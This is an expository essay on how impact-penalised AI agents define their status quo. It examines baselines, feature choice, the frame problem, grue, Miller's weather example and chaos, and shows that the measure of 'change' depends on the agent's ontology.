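# What counts as leaving the world unchanged: how an artificial agent's status quo depends on its ontology

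## What an agent's status quo consists of

In decision theory, an agent is anything that predicts the results of its available actions and chooses an action by ranking those results. It may be a person, a firm or a program that steers a robot. Many agents rank results only by how good they are. An agent built to avoid harm also compares each result with a situation it takes as given, called its status quo, and counts a change for the worse more heavily than an equal change for the better.

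Nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room will specify the box and the destination, but may forget the vase in between. People have already arranged most rooms to suit themselves, so telling the robot to leave things roughly as they are covers much of what the designer forgot. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the wishes the designer left out.

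A machine needs a vocabulary for describing the world before it can act on "roughly as they are". An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and states its model uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used the word for the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and noted that designers may also state the agent's goals in terms of that model. A *feature* is a variable in such a description whose value can change. The ontology of a simple heating controller might have two features, the room's temperature and whether the boiler is on. Researchers in logic-based AI call features fluents, and usually assume that fluents keep their values unless something changes them (the "law of inertia").

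The *baseline* is the state or course of events with which the agent compares an outcome to measure change, harm or benefit. Many baselines rely on a *null action*, the action that counts as "doing nothing" in a given design. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid world in which the agent can step in four directions, smash the vats next to it, or choose "noop" and stay put. The null action is easy to identify there but harder to identify for a car in motion.

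### Two choices

A status quo combines two choices: with which situation the agent compares an outcome, and in which respects it compares them. The analysis goes back to Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They studied agents that receive a reward for their task minus a penalty for disturbing their surroundings:

total reward = task reward − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

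Here d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets how much the difference matters. Designers can choose the baseline and the measure separately, and each choice has its own problems. One measure that Krakovna and colleagues examined depends only on how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act then gets the maximum penalty, so whatever the baseline, an agent that has broken one of a hundred vases has no reason to spare the rest.

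The choice of features can also go wrong independently of the baseline. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The idle plant is a sensible baseline, but mass is the wrong feature, or at least not sufficient by itself, because a kilogram of oxygen counts the same as a kilogram of poison. The system may therefore settle on a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic.

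Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, represent each feature as a function that takes a complete state of the world and returns one number. The agent compares the list of numbers for the actual state with the list for the baseline. An early proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), called for millions or billions of entries on that list, as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Anything that doesn't alter an entry counts as no change. Naiff and Goel add a third component, the model that predicts what an action will do. The choices of features and baseline already depend on this model, because it supplies the features and has to predict any baseline that never takes place.

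### Gains, losses and λ

The simplest way to weigh losses more heavily than gains uses one number, λ (lambda), which is greater than 1. Take each feature in turn and measure it so that a higher value is better. Let z be the change from the baseline, that is, the feature's value in the outcome minus its value in the baseline. Then

v(z) = z if z is zero or more, and v(z) = λz if z is less than zero.

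The utility of the outcome is the sum of v(z) over all features. A feature that stays at its baseline value contributes nothing. With λ = 2, an act that raises one feature by 3 and lowers another by 2 scores 3 − 4 = −1, even though the gain is larger than the loss. The sum makes sense only if somebody has already put the features on a shared scale by deciding how much of one is worth how much of another.

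The formula resembles the loss aversion that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. Their theory evaluates outcomes relative to a reference point, which may be the status quo, an expected outcome or a level of satisfaction, according to *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026). Kahneman and Tversky were describing how people choose. Strzalecki notes in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias* (2026) that the proposals for doctors and policymakers use the same mathematics to prescribe how they should choose.

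A little algebra shows where the baseline does its work. For every z, gain or loss,

v(z) = z − (λ − 1) · max(−z, 0).

So the agent adds up all changes at face value and then subtracts a penalty of λ − 1 for each unit of loss. The baseline does not affect how the face-value part ranks the acts. That part equals the sum of the features' values in the outcome minus the sum of their values in the baseline, and the baseline sum is the same for every act. The baseline can affect the ranking through the penalty, because changing the baseline can turn a gain into a loss.

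An ordinary utility function needs no status quo because it assigns a value to each outcome on its own. The agent takes the option with the highest value, or the highest average value if the outcome is uncertain. When λ is 1, the penalty vanishes, so there is no need to specify a baseline for measuring changes.

Suppose an agent manages two reservoirs with water levels of 5 and 6 metres. Both leak, and if the agent did nothing, both would fall to 4 metres. Plan P would leave them at 8 and 4 metres, and plan Q would leave them at 5 and 6. A metre of water is worth the same in either reservoir.

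| How the agent counts | Plan P (8 and 4) | Plan Q (5 and 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the levels, no baseline | 12 | 11 | P |
| λ = 2, baseline: levels at the start (5 and 6) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Q |
| λ = 2, baseline: levels without the agent (4 and 4) | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | P |

Nothing about the reservoirs differs between the last two rows. Only the baseline does, and the choice flips.

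Strzalecki makes the same point with a medical case. An old drug, the default, saves 10% of patients, and a new one saves 20%. A patient whom only the new drug would save counts as 1, and a patient whom only the old drug would save counts as −λ. Trials measure the two survival rates but not how many patients fall into each group. If surviving on one drug is independent of surviving on the other, the new drug rescues 18% and loses 8%, and an agent with λ above 2.25 sticks with the old drug, which saves half as many people. If chemists had discovered the better drug first, the same agent would prescribe it. Strzalecki finds it hard to believe that anyone who wants to do no harm would let the choice depend on which drug came first, and he is surely right about this pair of drugs. He grants that there may be a case for λ when the default is no treatment, so he is objecting at least partly to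 the baseline.

Other critics have argued that such preferences are incoherent because they break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk. According to Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, the axioms can fail if the agent ranks only realised outcomes, but they hold if it ranks complete lists of what would happen under each available action, together with the action taken. The agent can therefore be consistent, but it has to care about things that never happen. That seems hard to avoid for anyone who wants to count harm. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026), on rules for assigning treatments, requires a reference policy because harm is "inherently relative".

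### Three usual baselines

Research on side effects has mostly used three comparison situations, or baselines. The oldest and most obvious is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it leads to what Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had already warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an agent penalised for change will resist change from any source, including natural processes and other people's actions. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as baseline, the agent takes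 the sushi off the belt, because an eaten dish would count as a change from that state.

Designers therefore changed the baseline to the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts as the agent's doing. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. They suggested sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the AI would have something definite to reason about. Krakovna and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the agent takes the null action at every step from the start.

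The problem with this baseline is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. In another of the toy worlds, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

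How far this applies to an agent with the λ formula depends on the agent's features. If "the vase is whole" is one of them, the rescue counts as a gain and the agent has no reason to reverse it. If its features record only where objects are, and it counts any displacement as a loss, the agent again has an incentive to put the vase back.

To remove offsetting, designers changed the baseline to the state that would have followed had the agent not taken its most recent step. Lindner and colleagues credit this "stepwise" baseline to Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. Each step now counts against the agent only once, when the agent takes it. After the agent has lifted the vase off the belt, the baseline includes a safe vase, so putting it back would count as a new change. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase down on a moving belt,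 the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual fix is to run both situations forward in the model, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare the predicted futures.

Even so, some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should shut it again before the wind knocks something over. With the stepwise baseline and the repair, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the baselines then available either permitted both desirable and undesirable offsetting or ruled out both.

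All three are still in use, and the choice among them depends on the purpose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, ask whether deploying an agent did more harm than good overall, so they use the value of a world without the agent as the threshold between beneficial and detrimental results. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm an AI expects from a single decision against a default decision it could have taken instead.

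### A riverbank to repair

The features are harder to survey than the baselines, because there is no short list of usual ones. An example helps to keep the two choices apart. A flood has undercut a riverbank where the land of two owners meets, and a robot has to repair it. It can do so in any of three ways:

- (A) It shifts two tonnes of gravel from one spot to another within one owner's land.
- (B) It moves one boundary stone by two metres.
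- (C) It alters one line in the land register, the official record of who owns which plot.

If the repaired bank comes out the same each time, the robot has not yet acted, and nothing else of consequence happens while it works, then the three baselines coincide. The world at the start, the world had the robot never acted and the world had it not taken this one step are all the riverbank as it stands today, with its gravel, its stone and its entry in the register. Two designers who still disagree about which act changes least must disagree about the features or about how much a change in each one counts. Tonnes, metres and lines of text have no common unit, and the λ formula cannot supply one, so the formula by itself cannot determine which of the three acts leaves the world closest to how it was.

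## Why "everything else stays the same" depends on the choice of predicates

The obvious instruction for the riverbank robot is to repair the bank and leave everything else the same. Decades before researchers began to penalize robots for side effects, logicians working on AI tried to write down "everything else stays the same" so that a program could predict the results of an action. Their methods work only after somebody has chosen the *predicates*, the words for properties and relations with which the program describes the world. A predicate such as "is red" is either true or false of a particular thing, so applying it to that thing gives a feature with two values. Philosophers and logicians have shown in several ways how much depends on the choice of predicates.

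### Paint and move

According to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, the *frame problem* surfaced in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote axioms for starting a telephone conversation. The axioms stated what looking up a number and dialling it each require and what results from each act. Axioms like these don't imply that the caller still has a telephone after looking up the number. Hayes later described the problem as the lack of an economical way to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone.

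*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with two rules. Painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The two rules imply that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

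One can add *frame axioms*, which state what an action doesn't change. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N such axioms. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

Researchers therefore wanted to replace all these axioms with the law of inertia, under which properties persist by default. The rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, moving an object changes its colour if you move it into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express a rule with open-ended exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the technical problem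 is more or less solved.

The designer of a low-impact agent needs the law of inertia for two purposes, and both require a list of properties. The agent's model uses the law to predict what the world would be like if the agent did nothing. The penalty makes the law a standard of conduct by penalizing the agent for every listed property that changes.

### Fridgeons

The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the law of inertia in 1987 by asking what belongs on the list. His argument runs roughly as follows.

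1. The justification for assuming that properties persist is that most of them do. A typical action changes a few things and leaves the rest alone.
2. "Most properties" has a meaning only relative to some list of properties.
3. Call a particle a *fridgeon* at a given moment if and only if Fodor's fridge is switched on at that moment.
4. This definition uses the same tools as any respectable one, namely basic concepts and logic, so its form gives no reason to keep "fridgeon" off the list.
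5. When Fodor switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon.
6. If the list may contain such properties, an ordinary action changes an astronomical number of things, and the justification in step 1 fails.

Fodor concluded that the law of inertia needs a rule that admits sensible concepts and keeps out "kooky" ones, and that finding one would mean formalizing our common-sense view of what kinds of things there are.

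Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version of the frame problem the loosest and grandest of all and advise against taking it too seriously. It is weak as a complaint about logic, because a single short axiom can express what the switch does to fridgeons. But the number of changed features matters in practice for an agent that is penalized for each one. If its features include whether each particle is a fridgeon, switching off Fodor's fridge counts as a larger change than demolishing the house next door.

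Eric Lormand offers a remedy in a chapter of *Epistemology and Cognition* (Fetzer, 1991). A program can keep the definition of "fridgeon" in a dictionary and store its facts about the world in basic concepts only. If told that Nancy the neutron is a fridgeon, it stores two facts, that Nancy is a particle and that Fodor's fridge is on. When the fridge goes off, the program updates only one entry. Lormand makes an exception for defined concepts that a program uses so often that they must be readily available.

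His rule relies on a division between basic and defined concepts, which one could try to reverse by taking "fridgeon" as basic and defining "the fridge is on" as "some particle is a fridgeon". A decent reason not to is that a language with "fridgeon" as a basic concept has a separate entry for each particle, and these entries always have the same value, so together they record a single fact. A designer who removes duplicates ends up with one feature for the fridge. Fodor's argument therefore shows that an agent can't count changes over every definable property. It leaves open whether two equally compact lists of features could give different answers about what has changed.

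### Green and grue

Sometimes it isn't clear what it would mean for things to carry on as before. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985), a set of working notes, gives the example of a ball that rolls to the end of a circular track. Someone who describes the ball as moving in a circle and applies the law of inertia will predict that it keeps curving. Someone who describes it as moving in a certain direction at a certain speed will correctly predict a straight line. The notes call the common-sense prediction "language dependent".

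The best-known example of this kind comes from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). For a given time T, a thing is *grue* if it is green before T or blue from T onwards, and *bleen* if it is blue before T or green from T onwards. An emerald that stays green through T therefore changes from grue to bleen.

| What happens | In "green" and "blue" | In "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
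| The emerald stays green | green, then green: no change | grue, then bleen: a change |
| The emerald turns blue at T | green, then blue: a change | grue, then grue: no change |

Both languages have two predicates and can describe every course of events, but they differ in which course counts as constant. We can't choose between them in any simple way from past observations, because every emerald observed to be green before T was also grue.

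"Green" and "blue" are symmetrical in logical form with "grue" and "bleen". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before T and bleen from T onwards", which mentions a time just as the usual definition of "grue" does. The computer scientist Graham White therefore argues, in *The Frame Problem and the Semantics of Classical Proofs*, that it begs the question to call "grue" artificial because its definition mentions a time, as most people are inclined to do. He reports a more or less settled view among philosophers that nobody can pick out the properties that persist on logical grounds alone, and that the choice has to reflect the causal structure of the world. "Fridgeon", by contrast, is harmless for prediction. Lormand points out that if one particle is a fridgeon then the fridge is on, so it is correct to infer that all the others are fridgeons too.

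How much the choice between "green" and "grue" affects an agent depends on its baseline. Suppose a caretaker robot has to keep a green door as it is. If the robot uses "grue" and "bleen" and compares the door with how it was at the start, it will paint the door blue at T. If it instead compares the door with what the door would be like now without the robot, it seems to act just as a robot using "green" and "blue" would. This is because the actual and hypothetical doors are compared at the same moment, when they match in "green" and "blue" exactly when they match in "grue" and "bleen".

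The problem can return through the robot's model, however. The robot has to predict what color the door would be if nobody touched it, and if its model treats "grue" as the property that persists, it will predict blue after T. But that is a mistake about the world, and the robot can discover it after T by looking at any green object that nobody has touched.

### Minimising change

*Circumscription* is the best-known logical method for applying the law of inertia. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) describes most of the method's uses as ways of minimising abnormality. For the frame problem, a thing counts as abnormal if an event changes it, and the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow.

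The 1985 notes give an example with six blocks. Blocks 1 to 3 are on the table and blocks 4 to 6 are on the floor. Somebody then puts block 4 on the table. The program has one further axiom, which says that if a block is not abnormal, it is on the table afterwards if and only if it was on the table before. This axiom alone allows all the other blocks to have moved too, since they might all be abnormal. Circumscription selects the smallest possible set of abnormal blocks. Only block 4 has to be in that set, because it went from the floor to the table, so it follows that the other five stayed where they were.

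*Interpolation Theorems for Nonmonotonic Reasoning Systems* gives the general form. Let A(P, Z) be the axioms, where P is the predicate to minimise and Z stands for the predicates that may vary in the process. Circumscription replaces the axioms with

A(P, Z) ∧ ∀p, z (A(p, z) → ¬(p < P)).

Here p < P means that P is true of everything p is true of, and of at least one other thing. So the formula amounts to the axioms plus the condition that no smaller P would satisfy them. In the example, P is "abnormal" and Z is "on the table afterwards".

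White (2008), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, finds two faults with minimising change. One is that it can give wrong answers even with sensible predicates. In the "Yale shooting problem", someone loads a gun, waits a moment, and fires it at a victim. The expected history contains two changes, because the shot kills the victim and unloads the gun. But in another history the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives, so there is only one change.

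White also objects that "amount of change" has no meaning until someone fixes a language. The usual procedure lists the basic predicates that switch between true and false, and equivalent languages with different basic predicates give different lists. In the propositional case, where each feature is a simple statement that is either true or false, a suitable choice of basic predicates can make circumscription yield any outcome consistent with the axioms and with the action's *postconditions*, the facts that the action is bound to bring about. White comments that "a great deal is being smuggled in" with this choice, and he credits the proof to his earlier paper, *Intensionality and Circumscription* (2002).

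Suppose the painted object can only be red or blue, and can only be in the house or the garden. It starts out red and in the house, and somebody paints it blue. If the basic predicates are "blue" and "in the garden", painting the object has to change "blue" but doesn't have to change "in the garden", so minimising change gives a blue object in the house.

A program could instead keep "blue" but replace "in the garden" with "matched", which is true when the object is either both blue and in the garden or neither. "Blue" and "matched" can describe the same four situations as the original pair. At the start the object is neither blue nor in the garden, so it is matched. Once it is painted blue, "matched" stays true only if the object is now in the garden. A program that minimises changes in these two predicates will therefore infer that painting the object blue moves it into the garden.

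The same trick works for any single action that has to switch one basic predicate p and has no other fixed effects. With k basic predicates there are 2^k possible states, and p is true in half of them. Any state in the half where the action leads can be the chosen outcome. Within each half, every state gets its own string of k − 1 zeros and ones, with the starting state and the chosen outcome getting the same string. The new basic predicates are p and the k − 1 digits, which together distinguish every state that the old ones did. In the new language, the chosen outcome differs from the start only in p. Every other outcome that the action permits also changes at least one digit, so circumscription discards it.

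White prefers a method by Norman McCain and Hudson Turner, which requires an explanation for every fact instead of minimising change. An action can explain a fact, and so can persistence, since a statement that was true a moment ago and hasn't changed needs no further explanation. This deals with the Yale shooting problem, because nothing explains why the gun unloads itself. It also looked like a promising way to avoid dependence on language, since an explanation should still be an explanation when translated. But in the later of the two papers, White shows that the method "reduces the frame problem to the grue paradox", because it still needs a list of the statements whose persistence needs no further explanation, and changing the list can change the predictions.

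The consequences are worse for a low-impact agent. Suppose a robot has to paint the object blue and is penalized for each basic predicate that changes. If the basic predicates are "blue" and "matched", painting the object and leaving it in the house changes both, whereas painting it and carrying it to the garden changes only "blue". So the robot carries it to the garden. A program that only predicted this move would be wrong, and could discover its error by checking where the object was. The robot can't discover its error by observation, because its predictions are all correct and the mistake is in which changes it counts.

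### One difference or three

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty when they tried to define *truthlikeness*, or verisimilitude, which is how close a false theory is to the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, some falsehoods seem closer to the truth than others, so dividing theories only into true and false is too crude. One natural proposal is to count the basic features that a theory gets wrong. David Miller has objected to this proposal since 1974, using an example about the weather.

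Suppose the truth is that it is hot, rainy and windy. We can also treat this weather as the status quo, because in both cases we count differences from a fixed state. Cold, rainy and windy weather then differs from the baseline in one feature, and cold, dry and still weather differs in three. We can call weather *Minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. *Verisimilitude Vindicated* uses "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" as a second set of basic concepts.

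| Weather | Hot, rainy, windy? | Differences | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan? | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Cold, dry, still | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

Suppose an agent uses the λ formula with λ = 2 and counts each "yes" as 1 point. In the first vocabulary, the agent loses 2 points for the first change and 6 for the second. In the second vocabulary, these losses are swapped.

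Miller's example is harder to dismiss than fridgeons or grue. Neither vocabulary is wasteful, since each uses three predicates to distinguish eight kinds of weather. Each can define the other, because weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither. Neither definition mentions a time, and the example compares states at a single moment, so it applies whether the baseline is the starting state or the world without the agent. For any baseline and any two alternatives, relabelling the eight states, as with the painted object, gives a vocabulary in which one alternative differs from the baseline in one predicate and the other differs in all three.

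Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, rejects Miller's demand that a ranking of theories by closeness to the truth should stay the same when the theories are translated. He holds that a theory is close to the truth relative to a set of basic concepts, so two sets can rank the same theories differently without contradiction. *Verisimilitude Vindicated* also accepts that the ranking reverses relative to the second set. This seems reasonable for a philosopher comparing theories, who can report both rankings. But an agent choosing between two acts needs a single ranking, so its designer still has to decide which concepts to give it.

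Ordinary predicates can have the same logical form as "Minnesotan", so it also doesn't help to reply that a sensible designer would never use such a contrived predicate. Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. Suppose the wiring lights the lamp exactly when both switches are up or both are down. "The lamp is on" then means "the top switch is up if and only if the bottom switch is up".

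Both switches start up, with the lamp on. If the features are the two switches, flipping the bottom one changes one feature and flipping both changes two. If the features are the bottom switch and the lamp, flipping the bottom switch changes two features, because the lamp goes out, and flipping both changes only one. A designer who bans predicates defined by "if and only if" also bans the lamp, since it is on if and only if the switches are in the same position.

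Combining both lists doesn't help either, because the alternatives then tie. If both switches and the lamp count as features, flipping the bottom switch changes two features, and so does flipping both switches. In the weather example, if "hot", "rainy", "windy", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" all count, each alternative differs from the baseline in three of the five.

### Counting every predicate

Ties like these occur whenever the list is complete. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that, if every possible predicate counts equally, any two different things are equally similar. His result is known as the *ugly duckling theorem*, because by this measure an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

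The proof is by counting. Suppose there are n possible states. If we treat predicates that are true in exactly the same states as one predicate, each predicate corresponds to a set of states. Each of the n states is either in a given set or not, so there are 2^n predicates.

Now take two different states, s and t. They differ on a predicate if one is in the set and the other is out. There are two ways for this to happen: s is in and t is out, or t is in and s is out. In either case, each of the remaining n − 2 states may be in or out, which gives 2^(n−2) possibilities. So the number of predicates on which s and t differ is

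2 × 2^(n−2) = 2^(n−1).

Any two different states differ on exactly half of all predicates. For the eight kinds of weather, there are 256 predicates. Cold, rainy and windy weather and cold, dry and still weather each differ from the baseline on 128 of them.

An agent that weighs losses more heavily than gains would avoid every change if it used such a list. Of the 128 predicates that change, 64 go from false to true and 64 from true to false. If the designer has no reason to favour any predicate over its opposite and scores the truth of each as worth 1, then with losses weighted twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), every possible change scores 64 − 128 = −64. If the agent had to leave the baseline, it would be indifferent between the alternatives.

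The theorem applies only if the list is complete and the weights are equal. It does not apply to Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to track millions or billions of variables, because their list would still be a tiny selection from all possible predicates, and some changes would alter far more entries than others. This selection keeps their measure from treating all changes alike, so designers still need to choose the variables well, however long the list is.

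### Weights and natural predicates

The simplest response to Watanabe is to give up equal weights. Let w(P) be the weight of predicate P, and measure the distance between two states by adding up the weights of all the predicates on which they differ:

d(s, t) = sum of w(P) over every P that is true in one of s and t and false in the other.

All the counts above are special cases of this formula. If "hot", "rainy" and "windy" each have a weight of 1 and the other 253 weather predicates have a weight of 0, then cold, rainy and windy weather is the nearer alternative. If the weights on "rainy" and "windy" are moved to "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", then cold, dry and still weather is nearer. If all 256 predicates have the same weight, the two alternatives are equally near.

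There is little reason to weight all 256 predicates equally. Most are arbitrary combinations such as "hot, dry and windy, or else cold, rainy and still", and it's hard to see why anyone would treat them as seriously as "hot". But someone still has to choose the weights, and the formula works equally well with any choice.

The alternative is to exclude the troublesome predicates. One could admit only *intrinsic* predicates, which describe a thing independently of its surroundings. This excludes "fridgeon", since whether a particle is a fridgeon depends on a fridge that may be light years away, but it also excludes relational predicates such as "owned" that a designer may want to keep. It doesn't exclude "Minnesotan" from Miller's example, which is as intrinsic as "hot" and "rainy" because whether the weather in a place is Minnesotan depends only on the temperature and rain there. A stronger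 restriction would admit only *natural* predicates, following David Lewis's view that some properties mark real divisions in the world and others don't. This might exclude every troublesome predicate so far, but it requires a defence of Lewis's view and a way to tell which predicates are natural.

These arguments show that logical form doesn't single out one list of predicates, but there may be other grounds for preferring one. For example, someone who describes the rolling ball by its direction and speed predicts its path correctly, unlike someone who describes it as moving in a circle. Similarly, anyone who watches a few objects being painted will learn to treat colour and position as separate features.

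Grounds of this kind don't help us choose between descriptions of the staircase. One agent may describe it by the two switches and another by one switch and the lamp. Both can predict perfectly what each flip will do, but they disagree about whether flipping one switch is a smaller change than flipping both. People who use the stairs at night have good reason to prefer the description that includes the lamp, because they need to see the steps and hardly care which way the switches point.

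## The status quo in particles and in objects

Switches, lamps and riverbanks all consist of particles, so a designer could try to avoid choosing features by listing the position of every particle and telling the agent to disturb as few as possible. No real machine could keep such a list, but the idea makes a good first test because the designer doesn't have to decide which things matter.

At first sight, the list gives the riverbank robot a clear answer. Two tonnes of silica gravel contain about 6 × 10^28 atoms. A 50-kilogram boundary stone contains about a fortieth as many, and a milligram of ink in the land register contains perhaps 10^20. If we count only the atoms the robot handles, shifting the gravel (A) is a far larger change than moving the stone (B), and altering the register (C) is almost no change.

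### How far a disturbance spreads

The robot also affects atoms it never touches. When it swings its arm, it pushes air aside and slightly alters the gravitational pull on everything around it. No influence travels faster than light, so an act can affect only its *future light cone*, the places and times that a flash of light from the act could reach. But this cone includes the whole Earth within a tenth of a second, and gravity weakens with distance without ever falling to zero.

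These minute influences matter because they grow in a chaotic system. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, describes chaos as instability so strong that neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially fast. Air is chaotic at the level of its molecules, and Steane (2023), in *Irreversible behaviour of a gas owing to Unruh radiation*, briefly derives how quickly a difference grows.

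Compare two worlds that are alike except that one molecule sets off in directions that differ by a tiny angle Δθ_0. The molecule travels a distance ℓ before its next collision, by which point the two paths are about ℓΔθ_0 apart. If it then hits a molecule of radius r, the point of contact shifts by an angle of about ℓΔθ_0/r, and the direction of the rebound shifts by about twice that. So each collision multiplies the difference by 2ℓ/r, and after n collisions

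Δθ_n ≈ (2ℓ/r)^n · Δθ_0,

as long as the angle is still small.

For nitrogen at standard temperature and pressure, Steane starts with a disturbance of 3 × 10^−53 radians, which he attributes to quantum effects of the collisions. About 34 collisions, which take roughly a nanosecond, are enough to randomize a molecule's direction. Steane admits that the initial disturbance is a rough estimate, but his figures imply that each collision multiplies the disturbance by about 35, so an initial value a thousand times smaller would delay the result by only two collisions.

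Other estimates start from different disturbances and reach similar answers. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, supposes that a point of contact shifts by 10^−35 metres, the scale below which physicists doubt that length has meaning. If each collision multiplies the difference by 10, a cautious assumption, the molecule hits a different partner after 25 collisions, and the difference reaches everyday size after 35. The mathematician Émile Borel argued along these lines as early as 1914. Givental also reports a calculation, published by Berry in 1978, in which the gravity of electrons at the edge of the visible universe makes collisions unpredictable after several dozen. In a teaching note, the physicist Hammett estimates that a single such electron would have this effect after about 60 collisions.

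A robot's arm pulls on the air far harder than an electron billions of light years away does. Within a second of any of the three repairs, practically every molecule in the atmosphere will be colliding with different molecules than if the robot had stood still. The atmosphere contains about 10^44 molecules, so the atoms in the gravel add less than one part in a quadrillion to the total disturbance. Counted in particles, the three repairs therefore disturb the world by practically the same amount.

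In stable motion, by contrast, Givental notes that a small difference at the start stays small. The pebbles in the bank stay put while the air above them mixes. But solid objects can move chaotically too. Berry's example is Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn about the size of New York City, which tumbles so erratically that after about 100 days its initial state no longer helps predict its motion.

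Berry also notes that, strictly speaking, an isolated quantum system can't be chaotic, and he calculates that Hyperion's chaos would die out after about 37 years if nothing disturbed it. But sunlight falls on Hyperion, and a single photon is enough to destroy the quantum effect that would suppress the chaos. The air around a riverbank is no better isolated, so the problem with the particle count remains.

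### When the penalty stops guiding the agent

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty β · d from the task reward, where d measures the difference from the baseline. If d counts the particles that are out of place compared with a world in which the robot did nothing, then doing nothing gives d = 0, and every other act gives nearly the same huge number D.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for a careful repair and 12 for a faster one that sends the river through a village. Both incur the same penalty, βD. If βD is 11, the careful repair scores −1 and the faster one 1, so the robot floods the village. If βD is 13, both scores are negative and the robot does nothing. No value of β makes it choose the careful repair. If the baseline is instead the world at the start, the penalty doesn't even favour doing nothing, because the air rearranges itself whatever the robot does.

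Watanabe's theorem gave a similar tie by counting every possible predicate, whereas here the tie comes from physics and needs only one kind of feature.

The count fails in another way once the robot has started work, because it has already disturbed the air all over the planet. If it now seeds the clouds to bring on a storm that will wash the gravel into place, the storm adds nothing to the penalty, since the molecules it moves were already out of place. A stepwise baseline would include the earlier disturbance, but the robot's next movement would disturb all the air again and incur the maximum penalty whether or not it caused a storm. Adding up distances instead of counting particles doesn't help much either. A molecule stays in the atmosphere, so there is a limit to how far it can be from where it would have been, and once the air has mixed, a storm adds little to the sum.

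### Ignoring the small print

The obvious remedy is *coarse-graining*, which replaces a detailed description with one that treats many detailed states as the same. Armstrong and Levinstein do this with their long list of variables. Two worlds that agree on every variable fall into the same cell, however differently their particles are arranged. Let X mean that the AI is switched on and ¬X that it isn't, and let V stand for one complete set of values for the variables. One penalty they propose is

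R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|.

The comparison fails without coarse-graining, because a complete description of a world always includes whether the AI is running. Each world would have probability zero either given X or given ¬X, so the two sets of possible futures would never overlap. For the same reason, the designer has to leave out variables that depend too directly on the AI. The AI's own electricity consumption would reveal whether it is running, but the designer can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

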